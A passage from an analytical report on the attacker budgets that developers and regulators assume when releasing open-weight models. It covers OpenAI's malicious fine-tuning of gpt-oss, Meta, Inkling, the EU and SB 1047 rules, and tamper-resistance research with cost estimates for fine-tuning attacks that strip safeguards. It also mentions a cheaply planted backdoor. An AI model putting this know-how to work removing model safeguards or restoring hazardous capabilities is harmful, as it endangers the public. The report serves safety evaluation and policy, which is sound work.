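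A model could pass or fail the same test depending on which expert baseline the developer chose. On Tacit Knowledge, every model in the model card beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none beat the score for the experts' most common answers. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert as its indicative threshold, and every model fell below it.

METR's review also had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account METR published. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

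### The comparison with other open-weight models

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the risk the release would add to what was already available. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but usually not by much. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and its differences from all three other models on Gryphon Free Response were within the noise. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss was significantly better than the others even before MFT.

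Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become and probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it is. If an unmodified Kimi K2 matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss on a test, a fine-tuned Kimi K2 should do at least as well. The comparison is therefore a weak way to rank the models but reasonable evidence that gpt-oss added little on most of these tests.

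The result also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. When the work began, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main comparison model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI then concluded that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding a little capability, could still bring open-weight models to dangerous levels.

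### What a better-prepared attacker might have done

Several things that OpenAI's researchers did not try could have produced a higher score.

Wallace and colleagues describe their datasets as fairly small and incomplete. The cyber set, for instance, had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no real-world zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor). Their tools were also basic. Other researchers had improved results by having one model divide a task among several others, or by adding specialist software. Outside reviewers recommended generating many answers and selecting the best in every evaluation, but OpenAI did this for only part of the testing because it expected limited gains from doing more.

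The test's most important omission may be the text OpenAI had filtered out. Before training gpt-oss, the company removed documents about hazardous biology and roughly halved several other biology-related datasets. An attacker who can collect specialist data might find some of the removed material and train the model on it. Wallace and colleagues did not add the removed documents back to the training data, and they acknowledge that doing so could have added to the gains from reinforcement learning.

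Wallace and colleagues offer some evidence that attackers may get no quick benefit from training gpt-oss on more biology text. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been halved in the same way. After they removed refusals from both, the two models did about equally well on biology tests.

This comparison is weaker than a direct test because the two models may differ in many other ways, and because halving a broad collection of biology text is different from removing the most hazardous documents. Strict filtering did make a difference in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI could have tested the effect of filtering on gpt-oss by training a copy on the removed documents and running the same evaluations.

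Time limited the testing too. OpenAI accepted METR's recommendations only if it could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A company preparing a release needs some deadline, but an attacker who has the weights can keep working for years. In all, outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent.

The study therefore shows what an excellent machine-learning team could do with limited biological data and time. A group of experienced biologists with ordinary training software might do worse, or might do better because it knew which data to collect. Attackers in biology are most likely to lack data and specialist knowledge, so those parts of the budget most need a harder test.

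### Using an expert attacker to set a limit for novices

OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on whether a model gives meaningful help to novices, but the attacker in the test is an expert. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that using datasets a novice probably couldn't build helps them estimate an "upper bound" on the risk of uplift to novices.

The person who restores a capability (the restorer) and the person who uses it to cause harm (the misuser) can be different people. A novice working alone would probably restore less than OpenAI did, but one who downloads somebody else's restored model gets whatever that person achieved. If the most dangerous model that a restorer with a seven-figure budget can produce still gives novices no meaningful help, novices stay below the threshold whether they restore the model themselves or download a restored one. OpenAI was therefore right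 to assume a skilled restorer even though it was concerned about unskilled misusers.

The bound could fail, however, because the result OpenAI measured may fall short of U(B). A novice's budget Bₙ is smaller in every part than OpenAI's assumed B, so U(Bₙ) ≤ U(B), but U(Bₙ) could still in principle be higher than the measured result. One novice is unlikely to find something that OpenAI's researchers missed, but thousands of people sharing what they learn might eventually do so.

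The bound also doesn't cover restorers with more resources than OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights, which would be outside OpenAI's threat model. The start-up need not intend any harm, because, as Wallace and colleagues recognise, dangerous capability can be a by-product of training a model for ordinary science. The start-up could have the kind of biological data that OpenAI's test lacked, and a novice could then use its model without paying for any of the work.

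Another gap between the tests and the threshold is that the tests compare a model's answers with those of experts, whereas the threshold concerns uplift, the difference between what a novice can do with the model and without it. A model might answer well but in a way that a beginner can't follow, or it might help a beginner a great deal while scoring below an expert. Wallace and colleagues rightly describe most of their evaluations as benign proxies for important steps.

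### Findings from August 2025

When Wallace and colleagues wrote the paper, every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cyber operations. That is no longer true of OpenAI's models. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber operations, as a precaution, when it launched the model in February 2026. In September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical, the level above High. Biology scores have also risen. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that this later OpenAI model scored higher than any SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks.

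OpenAI hosts these newer models, so their scores don't measure what someone can do with downloadable weights. But given those scores, a developer releasing a model now cannot rely on the zeros from 2025 or treat o3 as a measure of the frontier. Wallace and colleagues expected something like this, writing that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High, and that developers would probably need new methods to keep releases safe.

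The published gpt-oss weights have not changed since 2025, but attacks on them can improve. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to create some of their biology training data, and an attacker today may be able to use a stronger model. A seven-figure budget could therefore produce a more dangerous version of gpt-oss now than when OpenAI ran the test.

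## What attackers do other developers and regulators assume?

OpenAI described the resources its simulated attacker could use to restore gpt-oss's withheld capabilities. Other developers usually describe the person who would use the model to build a weapon or break into a network. They seldom describe whoever might have retrained the model beforehand, and they hardly ever quantify that person's resources.

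### The misuser sets the limit and the restorer sets the budget

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has some of the clearest wording on assumed attackers. Its High threshold for biology and chemistry concerns novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background. One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, makes a similar distinction. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 level if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The CB-2 level covers weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as Covid-19, and Anthropic's example of who might misuse such a model is a team with moderate resources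 and expert support.

These definitions specify a misuser but no restorer. That matters little for a hosted model, because the company decides who may fine-tune it and on what data. A company that publishes weights needs an assumption about both. In the release rule, U(B) ≤ K, the restorer determines B, and the misuser helps determine K, because help that makes a novice dangerous may add nothing to what an expert can already do.

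Setting B to the resources of the person who misuses the model can reverse the decision. The invented model from earlier scored 30 as released and 45 after the best fine-tuning $1,000 could buy. Suppose that any model scoring above 40 makes a novice dangerous. A developer who reasons that novices can't fine-tune models would set B at zero, see a score of 30 and publish. One hobbyist could then spend $1,000 to raise the score to 45 and upload the result for every novice to download.

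### Releases that assumed no restorer

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that writes and reasons about code. Meta assumes that a malicious user "is not an expert in large language model development". For that reason it did no malicious fine-tuning, though it calls this a valuable direction for later assessments.

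Their assumption describes many misusers well, but not restorers. At two bytes per parameter, CWM's weights occupy 64 gigabytes, so they fit on the single eight-GPU server that a skilled developer might rent. A weekend of LoRA training on that server would cost about $800 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, which plenty of people could afford. Meta's tests don't show how much more dangerous that training would make CWM.

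Meta compared the unmodified CWM with three other open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. Each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at every hacking exercise. CWM solved 10 of 40 professional capture-the-flag challenges, and the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully compromised any of ten practice machines, even though Meta told them what kinds of vulnerability were present and supplied the answer to any intermediate step they failed.

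These results are decent evidence that CWM as released added little to what attackers could already download. However, Meta noticed that the models sometimes described a solution in general terms instead of carrying it out, perhaps because of their safety training. If CWM did this, the tests understated what a restorer could get from it. The same behavior in a rival model would make CWM look more dangerous by comparison, because the tests would understate what was already available. Meta saw signs of this behavior in gpt-oss-120b, which solved none of the hardest challenges.

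Other developers have published less. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type into its models, with no further capability testing. An attacker running the weights privately can ignore an input filter. Özcan and colleagues complain that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

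Google's public statements about its open-weight Gemma models are also brief. When it launched Gemma 3 in March 2025, Google said it had tested whether people could misuse the model to create harmful substances, because the model performed better in science, and that the tests indicated low risk. Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons by whether a model helps people with low to medium resources. As with OpenAI and Anthropic, this describes the person misusing the model.

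NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance on open-weight risk for organisations that run these models. For those organisations, the attacker who matters most may be someone who tampers with a model before they download it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, which summarises the guidance, also reports that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model using a public dataset and a rented GPU. Planting a backdoor is a different task from restoring dangerous knowledge, so the low cost of the first is little evidence about the cost of the second. Advice on checking a downloaded model also doesn't help a developer decide whether to publish it.

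### What Meta now promises to test

Casper and colleagues knew of no models except gpt-oss that had been tested with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers may miss harmful uplift and have a reason to build superficial safeguards that score well on standard evaluations. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee made the related complaint that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, and that there was limited evidence it had done so.

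Meta has since made a similar commitment. Its older policy, version 1.1 of the Frontier AI Framework, was vague about modified models. In it, Meta (2025) promised to account for tools that "a particular threat actor" might use to enhance a model's abilities, and said it "may" consider monetary costs and an attacker's access to computing power.

That policy described misusers in much more detail. Meta's CB 1 scenarios, which don't correspond to Anthropic's CB-1 level, involve small cells of people with low or moderate skill using known medium-impact weapons. CB 2 involves well-resourced groups of highly skilled people, and CB 3 a group with extensive resources developing a new biological agent. Meta did consider money in its cyber scenarios, asking whether a model could automate an attack for significantly less than the same services cost on the black market. That cost of misuse could be low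 even if restoration had been expensive.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) announced a more rigorous successor to the 2025 framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It keeps similar biological misusers but adds a restorer. For an open-weight release, Meta will consider "competent, incentivized" adversaries who can change the model's behaviour through further training. Meta will also train the model in the dangerous domain to try to find an upper bound on its abilities. The CWM report is dated a month later, but it applies the 2025 framework and compares CWM with models from 2025, so it isn't good evidence that Meta has ignored the new promise.

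Meta doesn't specify how much of this training it will do, but it promises that its reports will include details of the "time and resources spent" on evaluation. If those details cover the fine-tuning, readers will learn the B that Meta tested, but only afterwards, whereas Zhang recommends disclosing it in advance.

Meta is more open than OpenAI about part of K. Its cyber assessment starts with simple hacking challenges, each involving a single target with minimal defences. A model counts as moderate risk or lower if, given ten attempts per challenge, it solves fewer than 75% in every category. If a model does better, Meta must test it against realistic networks and software before releasing it. For open weights, Meta applies the 75% test after fine-tuning as well. If Meta identified the challenges, an outsider could therefore repeat at least the first stage with a budget they chose.

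Meta's biology example is harder to apply to open weights. For models above moderate risk, Meta wants strong evidence that safeguards hold. In its example test, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under every attack in a "typical" set. If that set includes further training like OpenAI's, which removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, very few open-weight models are likely to pass. If the set excludes such training, passing gives little assurance about a model that anyone can retrain.

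### Inkling and its fine-tuning study

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells a fine-tuning service, also reported fine-tuning tests before it published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes tests of "refusal-suppressed variants", which the company used to estimate what the model could do in CBRN and cyber operations with its safeguards removed. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which the company published two weeks after the release, also lists a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities, alongside internal evaluations and testing by four outside organisations. One of those organisations, FAR.AI, tried to elicit dangerous CBRN and cyber capabilities.

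Testing a model with its refusals suppressed is a real improvement over testing only the released model, because it covers an attacker who makes the model willing to comply. On one standard set of harmful requests, the released Inkling scored 98.6% for safety, within about a percentage point of every other model in the card's comparison. Scores like that measure safety only against an attacker with a budget of zero.

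Such a test doesn't cover an attacker who adds knowledge. The model card also gives no compute, data or time budget for the suppressed variants, so readers can't tell which attempts to undo the suppression the result covers.

Thinking Machines Lab based its decision about Inkling on marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing the weights would add beyond that of existing open-weight models. It reasoned that Inkling was not among the most capable frontier models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make a harmful capability easier to use. It concluded that a material increase in risk was unlikely.

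A marginal comparison reduces the need for an exact attacker budget, because any attacker who could retrain Inkling could retrain its rivals too. The developer still has to choose a budget if one model might gain more from extra training than another, since a model that trails its rivals at release could overtake them after $100,000 of fine-tuning.

Inkling also shows how the cost of handling a very large model can change. It has 975 billion parameters, and running it at full precision takes at least two terabytes of GPU memory, which sixteen H200s can provide. Renting those for a weekend would cost about $3,100, assuming $4 an hour each. A compressed version runs on a single server with eight H200s. Training needs more memory than running the model, but Thinking Machines Lab also offers Inkling through Tinker, its fine-tuning service, so a customer can retrain it without assembling any hardware.

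Services like Tinker sell infrastructure by the job, which weakens the argument from Tse and colleagues that mainly well-resourced actors will misuse the largest models. But the company running such a service can still watch for abuse and close accounts, so the service may not be much use to someone with obviously dangerous training data.

### Z.AI's restorer and the release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues distinguish between those who remove a model's safeguards and those who then use it more clearly than any of the developers above. They describe ordinary users running copies that a professional team or well-resourced actor has stripped of safeguards. Their framework therefore treats an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one. It permits unrestricted release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and maliciously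 fine-tuned copies.

The framework's well-resourced actor has a developer's means, so a literal reading would require Z.AI to spend about as much on attacking a model as on building it. That would also set B near its useful maximum. Z.AI presumably intends a smaller budget, but its testers can't tell from the definition how much smaller.

The framework's main practical example is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited dual-use risks and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then broadened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. A staged release gives testers and defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't raise the restoration cost of the released weights. Z.AI therefore still needed some idea of what a restorer could do with them.

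Hosted fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines Lab lists as one possible step between monitored access and open weights, could supply evidence about attacker budgets. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using it as a trial would usually avoid restricting the training data, to observe more realistic misuse. The developer could then see how much compute and data customers use and how far their models change. But the trial could miss careful attackers, who would have good reason to wait if they expected the weights to be released soon.

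### The EU Code of Practice and NIST's draft guidance

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about risks. Mistral had reportedly committed to the Code.

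Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree that their efforts to draw out a model's abilities will at least match those of the misuse actors in each risk scenario. The chapter sets no numerical budget. The effort required depends on the scenario, so a company considering state attackers has to test harder than one considering lone criminals.

The wording causes a problem when the misuser is a novice, because a company could read it as requiring only the effort a novice could make, which might amount to typing prompts. In an open-weight release, the relevant effort is that of the most capable restorer whose model the novice could obtain. The narrow reading is hard to defend because signatories also agree to use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, and to make safeguards robust to attacks, including fine-tuning attacks, given how they plan to release the model.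 Still, the Code would be clearer if it required companies to match restorers as well as misusers.

Some capable open-weight models may fall outside the chapter. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b. Assuming a round figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the level at which the presumption applies.

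The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a similar approach in NIST AI 800-1, its guidance on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, which reached its second public draft in January 2025. It recommends that developers draw up profiles of the actors who might misuse a model and the harms they might attempt. The guidance is voluntary and leaves each developer to decide what resources those actors have. A developer could follow it by specifying a restorer's compute, data, expertise and time, or by describing only a would-be bioterrorist.

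### Legal thresholds for modified models

Lawmakers have put numbers on modification, but to settle who is legally responsible for a modified model.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models under the AI Act generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider, with legal duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations when the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ when it doesn't. The rule is meant to spare companies that make small changes from duties intended for companies that build models.

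California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a comparable rule. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have taken on a developer's duties. Below that level, the modified copy would have counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care against critical harms from it too.

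The table converts these lines into money, using the same assumed speed and $2 an hour.

| Rule | Compute used in the modification | H100-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: one third of gpt-oss-120b's training | One third of 2.1 million processor-hours | 700,000 | $1.4 million |
| EU fallback, original has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.3 million | $4.6 million |
| EU fallback, other general-purpose models | 3.3 × 10²² operations | 23,000 | $46,000 |
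| SB 1047 | 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 21 million | $42 million |

Nearly every restoration discussed so far is far below the EU thresholds. A skilled developer's weekend of 400 GPU-hours is less than 0.1% of the 700,000 needed to become a provider of a modified gpt-oss-120b. Even a group with RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million would stay under that threshold, and a restorer with criminal intentions would be unlikely to file the paperwork even after crossing it. The one-third fraction measures how much work someone did on a model, and a small amount of work can remove refusals completely. The fraction therefore doesn't establish that modifications below it are safe, or that a developer need only test up to that point.

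SB 1047 came closer to setting an attacker budget, because it left the original developer responsible for copies that other people had modified using less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That much compute costs about $42 million at the assumed price, so the separate $10 million condition would have mattered only if the price of an H100-hour fell below about 48 cents. The original developer would thus have remained responsible for modifications costing far more than the seven-figure budget OpenAI later tested. But the bill required only reasonable care, and a court might have found it unreasonable to expect a developer to anticipate a $40 million attack.

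The bill also would not have covered many open-weight models. The processor time for gpt-oss-120b cost about $4.2 million, a small fraction of the $100 million a model had to cost for the bill to apply. In his veto message, Newsom made the related objection that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the largest ones. A cheap model fine-tuned for one harmful purpose is an example.

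California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, again sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It counts a developer's fine-tuning towards that threshold but doesn't specify an attacker budget to assume.

The table below compares the documents. "Not named" means that the threshold or rule identifies nobody who modifies the model.

| Document | Misuser | Restorer | Figure for the restorer's resources |
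|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, biology and chemistry thresholds | Novices at High; experts at Critical | Not named | None |
| Wallace and colleagues, test of gpt-oss | Novices, in biology | A skilled machine-learning team | Seven-figure computing budget |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | People with basic technical backgrounds; expert-backed teams | Not named | None |
| Meta, 2025 framework | From small low-skill cells to groups with extensive resources | An attacker using available tools to enhance the model | None; costs "may" count |
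| Meta, CWM report | Someone who is not an expert in developing language models | Assumed absent | Zero, in effect |
| Meta, 2026 framework | Much as in 2025 | A competent adversary able to continue training | None fixed in advance |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling model card | Not specified | Someone who suppresses refusals | None |
| Tse and colleagues | All four tiers, including ordinary users | A professional team or well-resourced actor | Comparable to a developer's; no dollar figure |
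| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first CBRN threshold | People with low to medium resources | Not named | None |
| Mistral's moderation framework, as of July 2025 | Users who type harmful inputs | Not named | None |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance | People who attack organisations running the model | Anyone who tampers with a model before an organisation obtains it | None reported |
| EU Code of Practice | The actors in each risk scenario | Not separated from the misuser | None; testing must match the actors' abilities |
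| NIST AI 800-1 | The actors in the developer's own profiles | Left to the developer | None |
| EU guidelines on modified models | Not named | Anyone who modifies a model, for any purpose | One third of the original training compute, to assign legal duties |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Anyone who causes a critical harm | Anyone who fine-tunes a covered model | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million, to assign legal duties |

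## How large are the budgets in tamper-resistance research, in steps and in dollars?

Researchers who build tamper-resistant models test them by attacking them. Every attack has to stop somewhere, so the researchers have to put numbers on a restorer's resources. The step counts they report are a poor guide to what an attack cost, and the steps themselves cost surprisingly little. The processor time for one of the largest attacks with published settings comes to about $18, although the data behind it cost far more.

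### TAR and the 500-step attacker

*Self-Destructing Models* (2023), by Henderson and colleagues, presented an early defence of this kind. Its subtitle gives the aim as "Increasing the Costs of Harmful Dual Uses of Foundation Models", which is more modest than preventing those uses. The method was for BERT-style models, an older type used mostly to classify text. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, addressed the problem for models that write text, using a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

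TAR simulates attacks while building the defence. In each round, the developer fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, measures how much of the unwanted behaviour comes back, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ × (unwanted behaviour after a simulated attack on θ) + λ₂ × (damage to ordinary abilities),

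where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. The second part is necessary because a developer could defeat every attacker by overwriting the weights with random noise, which would also make the model useless.

A defence built this way can stop only the beginning of an attack. In one version, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the simulated fine-tuning, and the attacker quickly recovered afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues changed how they measured the unwanted behaviour, and the defence then held for the whole simulated run. An attack longer than the simulated run could still expose the same weakness.

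Their assumed attacker has "reasonable compute limits", with 500 steps of fine-tuning as the example. They also assume nobody will use a significant fraction of the compute that trained the model. The second limit is far higher than the first, as the dollar figures below show, and the tests cover only the low end.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks with different data, batch sizes and learning rates, and reported that its safeguards survive hundreds of steps. The team added some of these attacks after finding that they broke earlier versions of the defence. This is good practice, but it means the developers knew many of the tests while they were still improving the method.

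### What other researchers found

Qi and colleagues soon re-tested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), as did Che and colleagues in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). According to O'Brien and colleagues, both groups found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. The longest attack by Che and colleagues in this area took only 16 steps. Qi and colleagues ran attacks of up to 1,000 steps, but some runs continued well after the attack had succeeded.

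In a larger comparison, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, including fine-tuning on harmless data. For each pairing of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result. They discarded any result in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that can no longer reason well isn't much help to a misuser.

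StrongREJECT rated each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 by how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 without a defense, and the copy protected by TAR scored 0.12 lower. But even before any attack, TAR had cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 0.45 to about 0.18. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

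Hossain and colleagues also tested defences against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 steps and with only 2% harmful examples in its training data. Some defences worked quite well. After tuning, a method called Booster cut the post-attack score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A paper that tested only this attack could have accurately reported a strong defence, but against the full-strength version, no configuration of Booster or TAR kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models tested.

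Larger models were no harder to attack. In a smaller set of trials, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93. One pass over that many examples, at up to 2,048 tokens each, would cost about 8 cents in processor time at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

The same gap between claims and re-tests appears across the field. Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while re-tests by other researchers put the state of the art at several hundred. These assessments overlap in authorship, as Stephen Casper also worked on *TamperBench*, the re-test with Che and *Deep Ignorance*, but Qi and colleagues reached a similar verdict on TAR without him.

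### Data filtering and the 10,000-step attack

O'Brien and colleagues reported much greater resistance for their filtered models. They attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific papers, which other researchers had assembled as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge. The attack made two passes over the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, while safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

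O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' scores did not recover, but an alternative safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, rapidly stopped working. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and that filtering had kept much of it out.

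The test stopped at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show when the defence fails, and a longer run or a better attack might have succeeded. Every defence, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, failed when the team combined fine-tuning with giving the model a passage that contained the answer.

An attacker who fully closed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models would also still have a weak biology assistant. On a set of biology questions chosen to be hard to guess, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the more strictly filtered one 34.7%, where random guessing would score 25%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 64.6%.

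Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive data filtering. They think filtering works best when a developer removes a whole scientific or engineering domain. They don't think it builds durable safeguards against simple tendencies such as toxicity, or for some niche science topics. They leave open whether it can remove offensive hacking skills without removing defensive ones.

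### From tokens to dollars

A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, the model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change its weights. The attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models therefore took

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

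At the earlier assumption of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an H100 would need just under nine hours. Renting it at $2 an hour would cost about $18.

Training the original model from scratch on 550 billion tokens takes about 1,800 times as much computing as the attack. The attack's cost also grows with the size of the model. The second row of the table shows the cost of the same attack on a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token. The table shows costs at two rental rates because prices vary.

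| Training run | Operations | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 305-million-token attack, 6.9 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 | $18 | $22 |
| Same attack, 49 billion active parameters | 9.0 × 10¹⁹ | 62 | $125 | $156 |
| Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,800 | $31,600 | $39,500 |

Even if an H100 cost $10 an hour, the attack on the small model would come to only about $90.

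By these figures, the two limits on TAR's attacker are far apart. If even 1% of the original training cost counts as a significant fraction, that is about $320 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, or 18 times the cost of the 10,000-step attack. Ten per cent is about $3,200. An attacker could therefore spend far more than researchers have tested and still spend much less than it would cost to train a new model.

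A high attacker budget means little for a model this small, because an attacker with $1 million could train the same model from scratch about 32 times at the lower price, or 25 times at the higher one. Researchers use small models because they can afford to train them repeatedly, but a developer worried about a $1 million attacker needs to know how filtering performs on models that cost far more than $1 million to train.

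O'Brien and colleagues also published enough detail to check the arithmetic. Their H100s averaged 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during the original training. To save memory, the processors discarded intermediate results and recalculated them later, which helped raise the total from 6 to 8.32 operations per parameter per token. The useful speed was therefore about 4.0 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, almost exactly the assumed figure. They calculate 15,632 GPU-hours for one model, within about 1% of the estimate in the table. Pretraining for all the project's models fell under a computing contract worth $476,000.

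The attack matches the estimate less closely. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours. If that was the time for a single run, it used nearly four times as many GPU-hours as the formula predicts and would cost about $136 at $4 per H200-hour. But the team did four runs, and if the 17 hours covered all of them, each took about 8.5 GPU-hours, very close to the prediction. Either way, the cost of a run is within the $1,000 that RAND assumes a hobbyist can spend.

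### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts arithmetic in one successful training run, so it leaves out several other things an attacker has to pay for.

One of these is memory. Ordinary full fine-tuning takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weights, their gradients and running averages of past gradients. A 6.9-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 110 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte H100 has. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, would need almost 16 terabytes, or about 111 H200s. A mixture-of-experts model needs less computation because it uses only some of its parameters at a time, but the hardware still has to store them all. LoRA needs much less memory than full fine-tuning.

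Renting 112 H200s for an hour would cost only about $450, but getting them to work together is harder, and a provider is more likely to question an order for 14 servers than for one. The memory needed for a very large model therefore limits an attacker mainly by requiring engineering skill and access to hardware, which the hourly rental price may not reflect.

An attacker who doesn't know the best settings must also pay for the runs it takes to find them. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with an attack. Forty runs like the 305-million-token attack would cost about $700 by the formula, or about $5,400 if each took 34 H200-hours. An attacker can spend less by testing settings on short runs first, but a developer who sets the budget at the cost of the best run assumes that the attacker finds the right settings on the first try.

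Reinforcement learning can be much more expensive than fine-tuning on existing text, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula covers only the training on those attempts, not generating them, and generation tends to use processors less efficiently than training does. OpenAI's seven-figure attacker used reinforcement learning, and $1 million would pay for the $18 attack more than 55,000 times. A test based on a cheap fine-tuning run therefore provides little evidence about an attacker of that kind.

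Staff time is probably the largest omitted cost. Two weeks' work by one engineer at an assumed $100 an hour costs $8,000, more than 400 times the processor cost of the 10,000-step attack. A volunteer may charge nothing, and good public software reduces the skill required. But for small and medium-sized models, anyone who can do the work can almost certainly afford the processor time.

### Why the data may cost more than the computing

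O'Brien and colleagues ask whether resistance to 10,000 steps is enough, and concede that this "is not a very large amount" of fine-tuning in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run more, and a few thousand extra steps add very little to the cost.

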